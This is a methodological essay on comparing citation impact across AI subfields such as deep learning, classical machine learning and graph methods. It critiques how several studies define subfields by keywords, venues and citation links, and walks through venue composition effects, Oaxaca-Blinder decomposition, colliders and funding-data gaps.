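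Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2019), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They applied it to about 134,000 arXiv papers, mostly in computer science, and identified two groups of words related to deep learning. Each word had a weight, and a paper counted as deep learning if its words from either group had a combined weight of at least half that of the group's heaviest word. A single heavily weighted term such as "neural network" could be enough, so in practice the method was fairly similar to a keyword search.

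The rule selected about 15,000 papers, which averaged 6.2 citations per year, compared with 2.5 for the rest. The rest covered all other computer science, including cryptography and databases, so this is not a comparison with classical machine learning. A stricter version of the rule selected only 1,604 papers. Klinger and colleagues checked samples from the two selections, found them similarly relevant and kept the larger selection. If they were right, the stricter rule would have missed about nine in ten of the relevant papers. They also note that an earlier study had put computer vision outside deep learning, while they found it to be one of the main areas that use it.

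### Classification by citation links

Papers on the same topic tend to cite one another, so researchers can also use citation links to mark out a subfield. *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research* (Méndez Isla, Mauro and Kozlowski, 2025) compares this method with keyword searches for finding papers that combine neuroscience and computer science. The researchers checked 522 papers from each method by hand.

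| Rule for selecting a paper | Precision | Pseudo-recall |
|---|---|---|
| Contains keywords from both fields | 60% | 44% |
| Appears in one field's journals with the other's keywords | 62% | 52% |
| Gets at least 25% of its citations from the other field | 40% | 30% |
| Makes at least 15% of its references to the other field | 54% | 42% |

Nobody knows how many papers belong to the subfield, so the researchers could not calculate true recall. They pooled all the papers that passed the hand check and calculated what share of the pool each rule had found. This method favours the keyword rules because the two keyword sets shared 54% of their combined papers, so many papers sampled from one set also counted towards the other's share. The keyword rules also had higher precision, which this bias does not affect.

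The topics also differed by selection rule. Machine-learning algorithms were the largest topic among papers selected by citations received, at over 10%, but were almost absent from the keyword sets. The set selected by citations received and the set with keywords from both fields shared only 3% or 4% of their combined papers.

Selecting papers by the citations they receive is a particularly bad choice for a study of citation counts, because it leaves out every uncited paper. If half of a subfield's papers have no citations and the other half average 10, the true average is 5, but the measured average will be 10. Selecting papers by their reference lists avoids this, since a paper's reference list doesn't depend on how many citations the paper later receives.

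### Three hard cases

Even experts would find some papers difficult to place. The table shows how each method would probably treat three of them in a comparison of deep learning with classical machine learning.

| Paper | Keywords | Venues | Text classifier | Citation links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares random forests with a neural network | Puts it in both groups | Follows the venue's label | Depends on the training examples | Depends on which method's papers it cites more |
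| Presents a transformer but never says "deep learning" | Misses it if that is the only search term | Includes it if the venue is on the list | Probably includes it | Probably includes it |
| Applies a standard network to medical scans | Includes it if the abstract names the method | Misses it if it is in a medical journal | Depends on whether the examples include applications | May miss it, because most of its references are medical |

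When a paper compares methods from two subfields, a study can count it in both, in neither, or in the one whose method the paper proposes. Counting such papers in both brings the two subfields' averages closer together, while leaving them all out removes work that may be unusually useful to researchers choosing a method. A study should apply the same rule to every comparison paper.

A study that identifies deep-learning papers by searching abstracts for "deep learning" would wrongly exclude "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer. Its abstract mentions neural networks but not deep learning. Adding "transformer" to the search would find it, but would also return papers about electrical equipment.

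Whether to include the medical paper depends on the study's question. It belongs in a study of how widely scientists use deep learning. But in a study of whether new deep-learning methods attract more citations than new classical ones, it would mix medicine's citation habits into the deep-learning average.

### Deep learning with and without graphs

Turker and Tan used keywords to select papers for their 2022 study of deep learning on graphs, which are networks of connected items such as molecules or social contacts. They searched Web of Science for "deep learning" and found 146,328 records. Of these, 4,338 also matched "graph".

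Both searches miss papers on graph neural networks that don't contain the phrase "deep learning", and both may include papers that mention a "knowledge graph" only in passing. Turker and Tan do not report checking a sample by hand.

The study compares graph papers with a set that already contains them. This hardly matters, because graph papers make up only 3% of the set. If they have 65% more citations on average than the whole set, they have about 68% more than the other papers. If they made up half of the set, the same 65% would mean nearly five times as many citations as the other papers.

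In journals, deep-learning papers as a whole averaged 18% more citations per year than graph papers, but at conferences, graph papers averaged 65% more. Across all publications the two groups were almost level, so the overall average would not have shown either difference.

Citations per year also rose with a paper's age. Deep-learning papers from 2014 averaged 11.1 citations per year, and graph papers from that year averaged 22.5. The averages were close for papers from recent years. Turker and Tan conclude that a paper's citations grow more than proportionally with its age, and that this effect is stronger for graph papers. But they compared papers from different years at one moment instead of following the same papers over time. Most papers get few citations at first, which would produce part of the pattern.

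The search term may also have contributed. In 2014, "deep learning" was a fairly new label that people developing the methods were especially likely to use. By 2022 it also appeared in thousands of papers that applied a standard network to a new problem, so the phrase probably selected more influential papers in the early years. The early average for graph papers is also unreliable, because they made up only around 1% of a much smaller literature and a few famous papers could have doubled it.

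### Five subfields at 13 conferences

Li and colleagues assigned papers to subfields by venue in their May 2026 comparison. They took their five subfields from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers at selected conferences. They collected DOIs from DBLP for papers published between 2000 and mid-2024, removed workshop papers, posters and short papers, and used the remaining DOIs to find citations in OpenAlex.

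| Subfield | Conferences | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | AAAI, IJCAI | 24,248 |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | 28,934 |
| Machine learning | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | 23,135 |
| Language | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 7,280 |
| Web and information retrieval | SIGIR, WWW | 23,025 |
| Total | | 106,622 |

The subfield names describe conferences better than topics. Four of the five most cited papers in "general AI" are about images, but they count as general AI because AAAI published them. Faster R-CNN is also about images, but it counts as machine learning because it appeared at NeurIPS.

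Li and colleagues' total for language is much too low. Ratul and colleagues collected 22,917 papers from the official proceedings of the same three conferences, although their counts for ACL and EMNLP cover 2017 to 2025. Ma and colleagues' count of 14,611 long papers from 2014 to 2024 fits the period better. Even if a quarter of those came from the second half of 2024, almost 11,000 would remain, and Li and colleagues' total should also include papers from 2000 to 2013.

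The study also leaves out many machine-learning papers. It includes 23,135 from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML combined, but other counts give about 26,200 for NeurIPS and ICLR alone. Ratul and colleagues found 28,829 NeurIPS papers from 2000 to 2025, or about 18,500 after subtracting 5,803 for 2025 and roughly 4,500 for 2024. Ma and colleagues report another 7,691 long papers published at ICLR from 2014 to 2024.

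Missing DOIs are a likely cause. A search that starts from DOIs cannot find papers without them, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they handled such papers. "Attention Is All You Need" is in the data although its proceedings version had no DOI, so its record probably came from another copy. Li and colleagues give the paper 21,210 citations in one table and 6,466 in their discussion of the data's limits.

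The web and retrieval total has the opposite problem. It implies an average of more than 900 papers a year from two conferences, nearly as many as the study found for the three big machine-learning conferences. ACM, which runs SIGIR, generally registers DOIs, and short items such as posters and demonstrations can have them too. The filters may have missed many of these. They certainly missed at least one item, because the study's list of the fastest-cited web and retrieval papers includes the entire proceedings of SIGIR 2024. Including short papers, which have low citation counts, would make the subfield look less influential.

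Li and colleagues accept that OpenAlex undercounts some papers, but argue that this should not much affect comparisons because every subfield uses the same source. However, OpenAlex seems to miss a larger share of papers and citations in some subfields than in others. Li and colleagues report h-indices of around 200 each for IJCAI, NAACL and ICLR, while Ma and colleagues, using mostly Semantic Scholar, found 196 for IJCAI and 187 for NAACL, but 494 for ICLR. Li and colleagues suggest that ICLR scores low because it is young, but that cannot be the main reason if another database gives it more than twice the score. Computer vision may deserve its first place in Li and colleagues' study, but its lead over machine learning is unreliable.

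### Why citations fell after 2020

In the same data, total citations rise with each year of publication until 2020 and then fall. Li and colleagues suggest that lockdowns may have disrupted collaboration and the spread of research, or that papers published after 2020 may not have had enough time to be cited.

Too little time to collect citations is a much better explanation than the pandemic, because it would produce a fall in the newest years of any such chart. The A* conference papers that Vrettas and Sanderson studied show the same fall, years before the pandemic. The number of AI papers also kept growing until 2023, so there was no shortage of new papers to cite earlier ones. If lockdowns had reduced citing in 2020 and 2021, papers from 2018 and 2019 should have lost citations too, since AI papers tend to attract the most attention about two years after publication.

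The pandemic may still have had a small effect. To find out, Li and colleagues could compare how many citations papers from 2017 to 2022 received in their first 24 months. If the fall disappeared, it would be explained by newer papers having had less time to collect citations. Otherwise, they would still have to separate the pandemic's effect from the effects of missing records and changes in the mix of papers.

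### What makes a boundary trustworthy

A study should have people check a random sample of the papers it selected, to estimate its precision, and another of the papers it rejected, to find what it missed. For the AI Index, the publisher Elsevier checked its method against papers that experts had judged to be definitely AI. This can show whether a method misses clear cases, but not how many unrelated papers it accepts. The sample also has to be large enough. Méndez Isla and colleagues checked 522 papers, which gave them a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, roughly half the margin from a sample of 100.

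Studies should report precision and recall separately for each subfield, and preferably also for journals and conferences and for different years. One overall figure can hide the fact that a method works well for journal papers but badly for conference papers. It also gives every paper equal weight, so a search with 97% recall could still miss the few papers that receive a large share of the citations. Studies should therefore check coverage of the most cited papers separately.

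Errors in assigning papers to subfields can shrink or widen the citation gap between them. Suppose deep-learning papers average 30 citations and classical papers 10. If a fifth of each group really belongs to the other, and the misplaced papers are typical of their true subfield, the averages become 26 and 14, and the gap falls from 20 citations to 12. A keyword search that misses mostly obscure classical papers raises the classical average, and one that misses famous transformer papers lowers the deep-learning average.

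The most convincing way to test whether a gap between subfields depends on how they are defined is to repeat the comparison with a different kind of definition. Two keyword lists may miss the same papers, so a study based on keywords should also try venues or a text classifier. Li and colleagues could classify their papers by abstract and see whether computer vision still leads when AAAI's image papers count as vision. Turker and Tan could add terms such as "neural network" and check whether graph papers keep their lead at conferences. If a gap appears under only one definition, researchers can look for the reason in the papers that the definitions classify differently.

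## How the mix of venues distorts a comparison of subfields

Two subfields can have different citation averages even if their papers receive equally many citations within each venue. If journal papers receive more citations than conference papers, the subfield with the larger share of journal papers will have the higher average. The same kind of composition effect explained most of the gap between journals and conferences in Rahm's figures for computer science.

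### Deep learning and machine learning in 5G research

*Machine Learning vs. Deep Learning in 5G Networks* (Turker and Tan, 2022) compared the two approaches in research on 5G mobile networks. Turker and Tan searched Web of Science for records containing "5G" and at least one term from a list.

| Group | Search terms, besides "5G" | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | "deep learning", "neural networks", and the names and abbreviations of several types of network | 1,407 |
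| Machine learning | "machine learning", "data mining", "clustering", "decision trees", "support vector machines", "random forest", "k-nearest neighbors", "naive Bayes", "association rule mining" and some abbreviations | 2,245 |

A paper can match both lists, for example if it describes deep learning as a branch of machine learning. Turker and Tan do not report removing this overlap, and its size is unknown, so it could make a real difference look smaller than it is.

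Another problem is that "clustering" has two meanings. In machine learning it means sorting data into groups of similar items, but network engineers also use it for grouping phones, sensors or base stations, which need not involve any learning. Some of the 2,245 records may therefore have nothing to do with machine learning. The other list has a similar weakness, because "neural networks" also finds papers on small networks that are not deep.

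Turker and Tan divided each paper's citations by its age, which puts very new papers at a disadvantage. Deep-learning papers averaged 2.256 citations per year and machine-learning papers 2.118, a lead of 6.5%. Among papers in SCI-Expanded journals, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.165 for deep learning and 3.162 for machine learning.

Turker and Tan compared citations per year for machine-learning and deep-learning papers in 5G research, separating journal papers from conference papers. Machine learning was 1% ahead among journal papers, and deep learning was 18% ahead among conference papers. In both subfields, journal papers had five to six times as many citations per year as conference papers. Turker and Tan concluded that deep learning had slightly more impact.

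The overall lead is reported without a margin of error. If citations per year had a standard deviation of 4, which is plausible for such skewed data, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.14. That is as large as the lead, so chance could easily produce a lead of that size.

### How much of the gap comes from the mix

The reported ratios are enough for a rough reconstruction. The journal and conference averages below are assumed values, chosen to fit those ratios.

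| | Deep learning | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers, citations per year (assumed) | 3.10 | 3.13 |
| Conference papers, citations per year (assumed) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| All papers, citations per year (reported) | 2.256 | 2.118 |
| Share of papers in journals (implied) | 66% | 61% |

The last row follows from the other three. If a share p of a group's papers appeared in journals, then

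overall average = p × journal average + (1 − p) × conference average

For deep learning, p = (2.256 − 0.60) ÷ (3.10 − 0.60) = 0.662. The same calculation gives 0.614 for machine learning. The calculation treats every record as either a journal paper or a conference paper, ignoring a few books and other items. Turker and Tan report that deep-learning work appeared more often as articles and machine-learning work more often in proceedings, so at least the direction of the difference in shares is right.

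The gap then splits into two parts. The composition effect is the difference in journal shares multiplied by the advantage of journal papers, here taken from the machine-learning group:

(0.662 − 0.614) × (3.13 − 0.51) = 0.127

The rest comes from differences between papers of the same type, weighted by deep learning's mix:

0.662 × (3.10 − 3.13) + 0.338 × (0.60 − 0.51) = 0.011

Together they make up the gap of 0.138, of which the composition effect accounts for 92%. This result does not depend much on the assumed values. With the same averages and any journal share between 55% and 75%, the second part would be between 0 and 0.024.

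Deep learning's 18% lead among conference papers amounts to only 0.09 citations per year, or one extra citation per paper every eleven years. Deep learning could have trailed machine learning in both types of venue and still led overall. If its conference papers had averaged 0.50 instead of 0.60, it would have been behind in journals and at conferences, but ahead by 2.22 to 2.12 across all papers. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

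Economists call this calculation the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition and often use it to study wage gaps. According to *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017), they call the first part the explained portion or composition effect, and the second the unexplained portion or structure effect. "Explained" means only that the measured characteristics account for that part of the gap arithmetically.

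The size of each part of the gap depends on which group's averages the researcher uses. If the researcher uses deep learning's journal advantage (3.10 − 0.60) instead of machine learning's, the composition effect in the 5G data falls from 0.127 to 0.122, which is 88% of the gap. The choice hardly matters here, but Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that it can reverse a conclusion. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of that gap with women as the reference group and −0.7 points with men, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

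Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions. With only two types of venue, the composition effect changes sign only if journal papers have more citations than conference papers in one subfield and fewer in the other. That did not happen in 5G research, but it could easily happen in a comparison between a subfield with elite conferences and one without.

Citations missing from Web of Science also affect how much of the gap the composition effect explains. If the database missed half of the citations to the 5G conference papers and none of those to the journal papers, the corrected conference averages would be 1.20 and 1.02, and the overall gap would hardly change, at 0.144. But the composition effect would account for only 64% to 72% of it, because journal papers would have a smaller advantage over conference papers and deep learning's lead at conferences would double.

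This does not show that machine-learning researchers would close the gap by publishing more in journals. Raising their journal share from 61% to 66% would mean moving about 110 papers to journals. The calculation assumes that each paper would gain 2.62 citations per year, the full difference between the averages, but some of that difference may come from selection.

### Confounders, mediators and selection

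Whether a study should adjust for venue depends on why venue and subfield are related. In *Introduction to causality in science studies*, Klebel and Traag (2024) argue that many studies of science lack methods that can support their causal claims. They recommend drawing the assumed causes as a diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first influences the second.

A confounder influences both the characteristic being compared and the outcome. In the 5G data, year of publication is a likely one:

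subfield ← year → citations

Deep learning's share of the combined records rose from 9% in 2013 to 45% in 2022, so deep learning papers tend to be newer than the others and have had less time to collect citations. Comparing papers from the same year removes this bias.

Whether a study should adjust for research area depends on what it measures. *CausalCite* (2023) estimates how much one paper contributes to the success of a later paper that cites it. The later paper's research area is a confounder in that estimate, because it influences both which papers the later paper cites and how many citations it receives. In a comparison of subfields, research area is what is being compared, so adjusting for it would remove the difference.

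A mediator lies between the characteristic and the outcome. Venue is a mediator if a subfield's customs influence where its researchers publish:

subfield → venue → citations

Jurgens provides evidence that topic influences venue. The study compared where established language researchers published in 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, and split the change in each venue type's share much as the 5G gap was split above. At general machine-learning conferences, 58% of the growth came from researchers sending work on the same topics to different venues, and a smaller part from their moving to topics that suited those conferences. The small decline at language venues came mostly from changes of topic. A subfield's venue mix thus depends partly on its subject and partly on habits that can change within a few years.

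The classic parallel is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but the gap largely disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, treats choice of department as a plausible mediator between gender and admission. Comparing men and women within departments shows whether each department treated them alike, but leaves out any effect gender had on their chances by influencing where they applied.

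Adjusting for venue narrows the question in the same way. If deep-learning engineers publish in journals because their results suit journals, the citations that journals bring are part of the effect of choosing deep learning. A funder who wants to know how many citations a deep-learning project is likely to bring should therefore include them, but an editor who wants to know whether deep-learning papers do better within the same journal should adjust for venue. In the reconstructed 5G data, the gap is 0.138 without the adjustment and about −0.03 with it.

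Venue can also be a confounder. An author might aim for a particular conference first and then choose neural networks because its reviewers like them. Venue would then influence subfield, and adjusting for venue would be right. Citation data alone cannot show which decision came first, and both orders probably occur.

A third problem arises when a study selects or groups papers by something that the subfield influences. The textbook gives the example of two diseases that are unrelated in the population, either of which is enough to put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, those who have one disease are less likely to have the other. A factor with two separate causes, such as hospital admission in this example, is called a collider.

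Venue may be a collider as well as a mediator, because a paper's quality also influences where it appears:

subfield → venue ← quality → citations

Suppose deep learning and classical machine learning each produce 50 strong papers, which get 10 citations each, and 50 weak ones, which get 2 each. The venue has no effect on citations. A leading conference favours deep learning and accepts all 50 of its strong papers and 25 of its weak ones, but only 25 strong classical papers and no weak ones.

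| Venue | Deep-learning papers | Mean citations | Classical papers | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading conference | 75 | 7.3 | 25 | 10.0 |
| Other venues | 25 | 2.0 | 75 | 4.7 |
| All | 100 | 6.0 | 100 | 6.0 |

Classical papers average more citations both at the conference and elsewhere, yet the subfields are equally good and equally cited overall. Adjusting for venue creates a false gap between them, and the simple average is correct.

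The 5G figures could hide a similar effect. Turker and Tan suggest that journals in SCI-Expanded may prefer deep learning when choosing 5G papers. If they do, the deep-learning papers in those journals were accepted more easily and may be weaker on average. Equal citation rates within the journals would then hide a citation advantage for deep learning among papers of equal quality. Their study has no data on rejected papers, so they cannot test this.

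*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) describes how selection may have biased a study of mentoring. The study, which its authors retracted after wide criticism, found that junior scientists with female mentors had fewer citations, but it included only people who stayed active in research. If female mentors helped more women to stay, the women who stayed without that help would have been unusually talented. Their citations could then make male mentors look better even if the mentor's gender had no effect on citations.

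According to the same work, researchers condition on a factor whenever they control for it in a regression, analyse groups separately, restrict the sample or normalise a score. A normalised citation score that compares conference papers only with other conference papers is therefore already adjusted for venue type. Restricting a sample to papers with at least 100 citations, as Ezugwu and colleagues did, is even riskier because it selects papers by the outcome being studied.

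### Four ways to adjust for venue

**Stratification** means comparing papers within each type of venue, as Turker and Tan did when they reported journals and conferences separately. It needs a reliable venue label for every paper and enough papers from both subfields in each group. It cannot work when subfields are defined by their conferences, as they were in Li and colleagues' study.

Venues within the same broad group can still differ. In Ma and colleagues' figures, the mean citation count for ICLR was six times that for IJCAI, though both are conferences. Several 5G journals, including *IEEE Communications Letters*, published a share of the deep-learning papers more than 50% larger than their share of the machine-learning papers. If those journals are unusually well cited, they also raise deep learning's journal average, which is a second composition effect.

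Comparing papers within a single journal would avoid this distortion, but the samples would be small. *IEEE Access* published about 9.7% of the 5G records, or roughly 140 deep-learning papers and 220 machine-learning papers. With a standard deviation of 4, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 0.44, three times the overall gap between the two subfields.

**Standardisation** combines the separate comparisons by giving both subfields the same venue mix. The implied journal share for both 5G groups combined is 63%. With that mix, deep learning would average 0.63 × 3.10 + 0.37 × 0.60 = 2.18 citations per year and machine learning 2.17. The lead shrinks from 6.5% to less than 1%.

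The result of an adjusted comparison can depend on the standard mix of journals and conferences. In Turker and Tan's study of deep learning on graphs, deep-learning papers as a whole averaged 18% more citations than graph papers in journals, but graph papers averaged 65% more at conferences. Graph papers had similar averages in both types of venue. If that average is set to 100, deep-learning papers average 118 in journals and about 61 at conferences. Deep learning then leads if journals make up more than 69% of the standard mix, and graph papers lead if they make up less. The two separate comparisons are therefore much more informative than a single adjusted figure.

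**Matching** pairs each paper with a similar one from the other group. A comparison of subfields could pair papers from the same venue and year, then average the differences in citations. Matching needs a large pool of possible partners and leaves out papers without a good one, so the result describes only the matched papers. Jurgens, for example, could compare papers by the same author only for the 4,015 authors who had published at both kinds of venue.

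Jurgens matched papers by their text to hold the topic constant while comparing venues. A comparison of subfields should not match on text, because that would remove much of the difference between deep learning and other methods.

Even closely matched papers can differ in ways that nobody recorded. *Position* (2024), a paper on social media influencers in AI, reports that papers shared by one influencer had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 in a control group. The influencer may have brought attention to the papers, or may have been good at spotting papers that were about to become popular.

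**Regression** estimates the contributions of several factors at once. A simple version for this problem would be

ln(1 + citations) = a + b × deep learning + c × journal + a term for each year

where "deep learning" and "journal" equal 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. The coefficient b compares the subfields among papers from the same type of venue and the same year. If b were 0.05, deep-learning papers would have about 5% more citations, apart from the small distortion caused by adding 1. Because of the logarithm, b says more about typical papers than about total citations.

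Regression requires every factor to be recorded for every paper and the formula to be roughly right. The formula above assumes that the deep-learning effect is the same in journals and at conferences. In the graph study the two differences had opposite signs, so b would average them to nearly zero. Adding a term for papers that are both deep learning and in a journal would solve this. Regression can also produce an answer when the two subfields share hardly any venues, by extrapolating from the formula without any warning in the output.

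*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) used venue and early citations to predict how highly cited papers would later become, and found that early citations explained far more than venue. This is useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence that venues matter little. Publication at a prominent venue may bring a paper early citations, which then lead to later ones. Early citations would then be a mediator, and adding them to a regression would remove part of the venue's effect from the estimate.

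### Whether deep learning will have more impact in future

Turker and Tan also predicted that deep-learning studies of 5G would have greater scientific impact in future than machine-learning studies. They based this on average citations per year over the last five years, which they reported as 2.89 for deep learning and 2.11 for machine learning. This 37% gap is much larger than the overall gap of 6.5%.

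They calculated the two figures by combining the last five bars of a chart showing the average for each publication year. They do not say how they weighted the years, but 2.89 is very unlikely to be an average over papers. The average for all 1,407 deep-learning papers is 2.256. If the recent papers averaged 2.89, the older ones would have to make up at least 22% of the total, or about 310 papers, even if none of them had been cited. Yet deep learning only became common in 5G research around 2017, and papers from that year had the highest average of any year.

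Giving every year equal weight would explain the discrepancy. The invented figures below show how.

| Year | Papers | Mean citations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60 | 4.5 |
| 2019 | 180 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 320 | 3.0 |
| 2021 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 440 | 1.0 |

The average of the five yearly means is 2.9, but the average over the 1,400 papers is 2.3. The 60 papers from 2018 affect the first figure as much as the 440 from 2022. Weighting each year equally favours a subfield whose early papers were few and well cited, as in deep learning in 5G. For machine learning, the average of the yearly means is 2.11, almost the same as the overall average of 2.118.

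Even a correctly weighted average would not support the prediction, because it describes only papers that already exist. The yearly averages for deep learning peaked between 2017 and 2019 and then fell, probably because the newest papers have had less time to be cited rather than because interest declined. Predicting a future rise would still require separate evidence. The best evidence in the study is deep learning's growing share of publications. This supports predicting more deep-learning papers, which may cite earlier deep-learning work, but it does not show that the average new deep-learning paper will be cited more than a machine-learning paper in the same journal.

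### Later studies

No later study appears to have repeated the 5G comparison with an adjustment for venue. The closest on deep learning is Ochiai and Matsuo's *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025). They used 318,061 papers from AI venues, mostly conferences, so the mix of journals and conferences could not have had much effect on their results. They divided the papers into those on neural networks and all others, and compared the years before a neural network's success in a 2012 image-recognition contest (2007–2011) with the years after it (2013–2017).

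Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

effect = (after − before, neural networks) − (after − before, other papers)

On a relative version of this measure, the number of neural-network papers grew by 42% more than the number of other papers in computer vision, by 35% more in language research, and by 4% to 6% more in the other four areas. The study's citation results show only how often papers in one area cite those in another, such as speech papers citing work on vision, not which papers received more citations.

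The method also assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the breakthrough. Ochiai and Matsuo tested this assumption on earlier years and found that it failed in most areas, so some of the extra growth may have already been under way. The groups are also not independent. When a researcher switches from another method to neural networks, one group gains a paper and the other loses one, so the comparison counts the same change twice.

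Jurgens came closer to the necessary calculation while asking a different question. The regression compares papers by the same author and includes venue, year and 50 topic groups. Its topic coefficients would show which topics within language research attract more citations after adjusting for venue, but the study does not report them. Even if published, they would not allow a comparison of deep learning with classical methods.

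A researcher could now test the 5G prediction, because papers from 2018 to 2022 have all had at least four years to collect citations. The test would count each paper's citations over its first four years and compare deep learning with classical methods within the same journals. The researcher would have to put papers that match both lists in a separate group and check by hand what "clustering" means in a sample of the rest.

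## Funding and country as rival explanations

Besides appearing in different venues, the deep-learning papers on 5G name a funder more often than the machine-learning papers do, and a larger share of them come from China. Either difference could contribute to the citation gap. Both are harder to adjust for than venue, because databases omit many funders and a paper with authors in several countries can't be assigned to just one.

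### How databases record funding

Authors normally name their funders in a paper's acknowledgements, and databases take the names from there. Web of Science began collecting this information in August 2008, according to *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas, 2016). Web of Science stores the acknowledgement text, the funders' names and any grant numbers. Scopus added funding fields in July 2013. *Open funding metadata* reports that until recently OpenAlex had only the funding information registered with Crossref. In January 2026 OpenAlex announced that it was also searching the full text of papers for funders.

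Even a clear funding statement can be hard to turn into data. The Leiden Madtrics blog post *Acknowledging the Difficulties* compares how four databases recorded the funding of one biology paper. The paper's authors acknowledged a grant from the American Heart Association, and support from the US Department of Energy for an X-ray facility they had used. Web of Science recorded only the department, and Crossref only the association. Scopus listed both but split the department into three funders. Dimensions added the facility's host laboratory, which the authors had not mentioned.

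In *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026) matched the funder names in Web of Science to known organisations and checked 250 articles by hand. The matched records contained 73% of the funders named in the articles, and 96% of the funders they listed were correct. The records included at least one correct funder for 98% of the articles, but every funder for only 54%. Studies of whether a paper had any funding should therefore contain fewer errors than studies of who funded it.

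The check provides little evidence about funded papers with no funding record at all, because for OpenAlex and Dimensions it sampled only papers with at least one recorded funder. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found that Scopus lacked the funding statement for 5 of 14 papers that had one, and Web of Science for 2. Fourteen papers are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that databases do omit some funding statements.

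A paper with no funding statement may still have been funded. Suppose a Google employee and a university professor each write a paper. Google pays the employee's salary and computing bills, so the employee may have no grant to acknowledge. The professor has a small grant from Google and thanks the company for it. A study based on acknowledgements would class the professor's paper as industry-funded and the employee's as unfunded, although Google spent far more on the employee's. In their review of earlier research, Paul-Hus and colleagues note that authors may also thank a funder that did not support the work, to make a grant look productive.

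Funding records also depend on a publication's type and language. Between 2009 and 2015, Web of Science had funding text for 58% of articles and 48% of reviews, but for almost no other type of document. The share was 44% for publications in English and below 1% for those in Spanish, German or French. Paul-Hus and colleagues did not examine the conference index, so it is unclear how often Web of Science recorded funding for conference papers.

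### Why funded papers might have more citations

Early studies disagreed about whether funded papers have more citations. Paul-Hus and colleagues describe a 1992 study of 391 papers that found no relationship. A later study in information science found that citations were associated with the journal and the author's nationality but not with funding. Another in the same field found that funded papers had substantially more citations.

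If funded papers do have more citations, the reason may be that funders try to choose strong teams, whose papers would probably have been widely cited without the grants. This selection would produce a gap even if the grants had no effect on citations.

Money can also improve the research itself. In AI, it buys computing power and data, which let a team run experiments that others cannot afford. This probably matters more for large neural networks than for decision trees, which can often run on an ordinary computer. The same grant could therefore bring more citations in one subfield than in another.

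A large company can also make a paper more visible, and it often hires researchers whose work is already well known. Companies produce shared tools too, and Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a software library created by Meta. Researchers who use PyTorch in their experiments often cite the paper that introduced it, so that paper's citations reflect how many people use the software. Those citations are deserved, but they don't show that company funding makes an ordinary research paper more influential.

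### Industry funding at ten AI conferences

Gnewuch and Ruas measured the citation gap in December 2025, using 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences in Scopus. They extracted 78,333 funder names from these papers and the work connected to them by citations. One person checked the names that appeared in at least ten papers, which were about 5% of the names but covered 74% of all mentions. Software then searched the remaining names for known companies.

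| Recorded funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Other funders | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The median industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding, and almost nine times as many as the median paper with no recorded funder. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, and they appear in the medians as well as the means, so a few famous papers cannot explain them. The PyTorch paper cannot have contributed because it appeared at NeurIPS, which is not among the ten conferences.

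The comparison does not adjust for year, conference or subfield. The papers appear to date from 2018 to 2022, and the Scopus data from July 2024, so the oldest papers had about six years to collect citations and the newest had less than two. The share of papers with no recorded funder also varied by subfield, from 53% at the machine-learning conferences to 36% at the language conferences and 27% at the general AI conferences.

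Incomplete Scopus records could also create part of the gap. If a paper's record lacks both the funding statement and many of the citations, the paper would join the "none recorded" group with a citation count that is too low. Short workshop papers could have a similar effect if they are less likely to name a funder. The study includes 8,674 ACL papers, while Ratul and colleagues found only 9,693 in ACL's official proceedings over nine years. If the 8,674 cover just five years, they probably include many workshop papers.

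The study's totals are also inconsistent. Multiplying each group's mean by its number of papers gives about 6.7 million citations, but Gnewuch and Ruas say they analysed about 2.3 million citations to AI papers. They may have counted citations differently for the two figures, but they don't explain the difference.

NeurIPS is missing from the study because Gnewuch and Ruas could not match it, ECCV or WWW to Scopus. They replaced the three conferences with ICML, ICCV and WSDM. They do not say whether Scopus lacked the original three or listed them under other names, though other names seem more likely. NeurIPS publishes its papers as *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems*, ECCV's appear in a Springer book series, and WWW is now called the Web Conference. Searching Scopus for those titles would settle the question. Either way, the study leaves out the largest machine-learning conference,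 where many company researchers publish.

### Two misleading percentages

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those without. These shares are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers:

570 ÷ 4,801 = 11.9%

893 ÷ 25,190 = 3.5%

380 ÷ 19,820 = 1.9%

As with the AI conferences, this ratio falls as a group grows. If we split the 25,190 papers with other funding at random into five equal groups, and h grows as the 0.4 power of the number of papers, each group would have an h-index of about 469. Its "highly cited" share would be 9.3% instead of 3.5%. Most of the apparent gap with industry-funded papers would disappear, even though each paper would have the same number of citations as before.

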